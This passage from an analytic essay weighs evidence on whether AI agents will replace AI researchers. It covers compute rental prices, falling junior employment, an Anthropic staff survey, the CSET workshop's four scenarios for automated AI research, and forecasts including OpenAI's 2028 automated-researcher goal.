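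Chip prices may be a better indicator of automation than researchers' pay. Benjamin Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if AI could fully replace remote workers, companies would bid up the price of computing until it approached a white-collar wage, which he puts at about $50 an hour. In the first half of 2026, one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $2 an hour to rent, and Todd thinks it could run about ten copies of a model like GPT-5. At that price, companies were valuing ten copies at less than one employee. But the price had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Todd doesn't know whether the rise was a temporary effect of popular coding tools, and a shortage of new chips would also raise the price.

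### Junior posts

Junior staff mostly do execution, so they should be the first to lose work to agents. The best-known evidence comes from the wider economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that by mid-2025 employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

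AI is only one possible cause. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, interest rates then rose, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. The economists compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects everyone in a firm equally, and the result held when they left out technology companies. That makes interest rates a weaker explanation, though a firm that needs to save money may still find it easiest to stop hiring graduates. The decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when AI could do much less than it can now, so some employers may have cut junior posts because of what they expected AI to do.

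Unlike these firms, AI laboratories are expanding so quickly that they can reduce the share of junior staff without dismissing anyone. The only direct evidence on whether their models could do a junior researcher's job is a staff survey. Todd reports that Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6, so the change seems sudden.

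The apparent rise since Opus 4.6 probably wasn't real, because Anthropic got the count of zero for that model only after questioning the doubters again. In the first answers, 5 of 16 people had some doubt about Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 had some about the newer model. Anthropic suspects that the newer figure would also fall after discussion. With so few people and such changeable answers, the surveys can't show whether the risk to junior researchers rose between the two models.

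If laboratories do hire fewer beginners, they may later run short of experts. The weapons laboratories needed about ten years to train a designer fully, and a research leader in AI may need nearly as long, so a laboratory that stopped hiring juniors today would notice the gap in the 2030s. The gap won't matter if agents can lead research by then, but otherwise the laboratory will lack the people it most needs, in exchange for a small saving on salaries. Each company also has a reason to train too few experts, because it can hope to hire those its rivals have trained.

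Beginners might also learn faster. A beginner whose agents run twenty experiments a week sees far more ideas succeed and fail than her boss did at the same age. She learns less if the agents also choose the experiments and explain the results, because she never has to make a prediction and find out that it was wrong.

### Why experts disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that participants with firm views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much sooner. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different processes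 in mind.

| Process | What happens to AI progress | What happens to human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way. | Their part in the work falls towards zero. |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but each improvement does too little to sustain the next, and progress levels off. | Agents take over more and more of their work. |
| Amdahl's law | Progress stays manageable, because some steps resist automation. | They do those steps and remain closely involved. |
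| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast. | They keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. |

Staff growth at Anthropic and OpenAI fits the last two rows best, but it doesn't rule out an explosion, which also begins with AI giving people only a small boost.

More evidence may not settle the argument, because each side can explain away the other's findings. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software that connected the model to the computer. Likewise, when agents take over more tasks, those who expect fast progress think these tasks will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress suspect that the first tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress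 only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner.

Some observations would still favour one view over the other. Toner and colleagues arrange research work as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting a strategy, and suggest timing how long AI takes to climb each rung. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. TasteVal's results have since supported the fast side, but only slightly, because a forty-hour experiment is much smaller in scope than a strategy. Toner and colleagues also warn that evidence about the top rung may appear only shortly before full automation.

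Two of their other proposals bear directly on replacement. A laboratory could record how much of its computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, which would show how far its leaders trust an agent's research taste when allocating their own chips. It could also list the tasks that researchers take up once agents have freed their time. People still have a place if the list keeps filling with work that agents can't do, but they may not if researchers mostly wait for results and approve them.

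Hiring is a slower signal of automation. A laboratory that dismissed junior engineers and recruited research scientists would show that it expected to automate junior engineering before research. But if automation came quickly, agents could take over people's work before the laboratory changed its hiring plans.

### Dates

Forecasts from two years ago now look cautious about engineering. In 2024 Owen asked eight AI researchers and engineers what AI would do for their work over the next five years. The two most optimistic expected agents to turn a plain-English description into working code and a finished experiment, which could automate half or more of their work at the time. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The remaining four expected useful assistants that could rarely do a whole task.

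Agents now do much of what the optimists described, three years before the forecast period ends. According to Todd, even Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks Anthropic's staff greatly overstate their gains, put the true figure at about 60% in the first half of 2026, above the upper limit of 50%. All eight people also agreed that AI would not take over forming hypotheses or analysing results within the five years. That prediction has been more accurate so far, but TasteVal and the conversations behind GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it may not hold until 2029.

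Owen also cites a large survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, whose respondents expected much slower progress. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that machines could do every kind of work, including all of an AI researcher's tasks, by 2044. Individual answers ranged from a few years to centuries. The 2044 date is a rough guide at best, because the question was not specifically about AI research and differently worded questions produced different dates. It is also a forecast of complete automation, and a laboratory could lose most of its research jobs long before machines could do every task.

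OpenAI has set the most definite date. In October 2025 Altman announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This is a target rather than a prediction, and OpenAI has reason to set an ambitious one because it wants to attract investors and recruits. Like OpenAI's definition of a research intern, the goal does not specify how much a person may help. A researcher who joins at the end of 2026 would start about 15 months before the deadline, so OpenAI's hiring suggests that it either doubts the date or thinks 15 months of work is enough to justify hiring someone.

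A model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a similar date. According to Todd, it starts with AI that makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive. He estimates that this makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs chips. In the model, AI begins to drive its own rapid improvement about two years later, around the middle of 2028. The two-year figure depends on settings chosen by one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo. Todd himself expects such a take-off in three to four years if current trends continue, and in one to two if they are speeding up.

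Few people in these disputes doubt that AI will write the code. Many who forecast early dates expect that once a model can plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks, it will be able to do so over several months, because the skills are the same. A commenter on Todd's essay used to agree, but now points out that a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to guide a million-line project for several years. People usually need many years of experience to take that step, and some never do.
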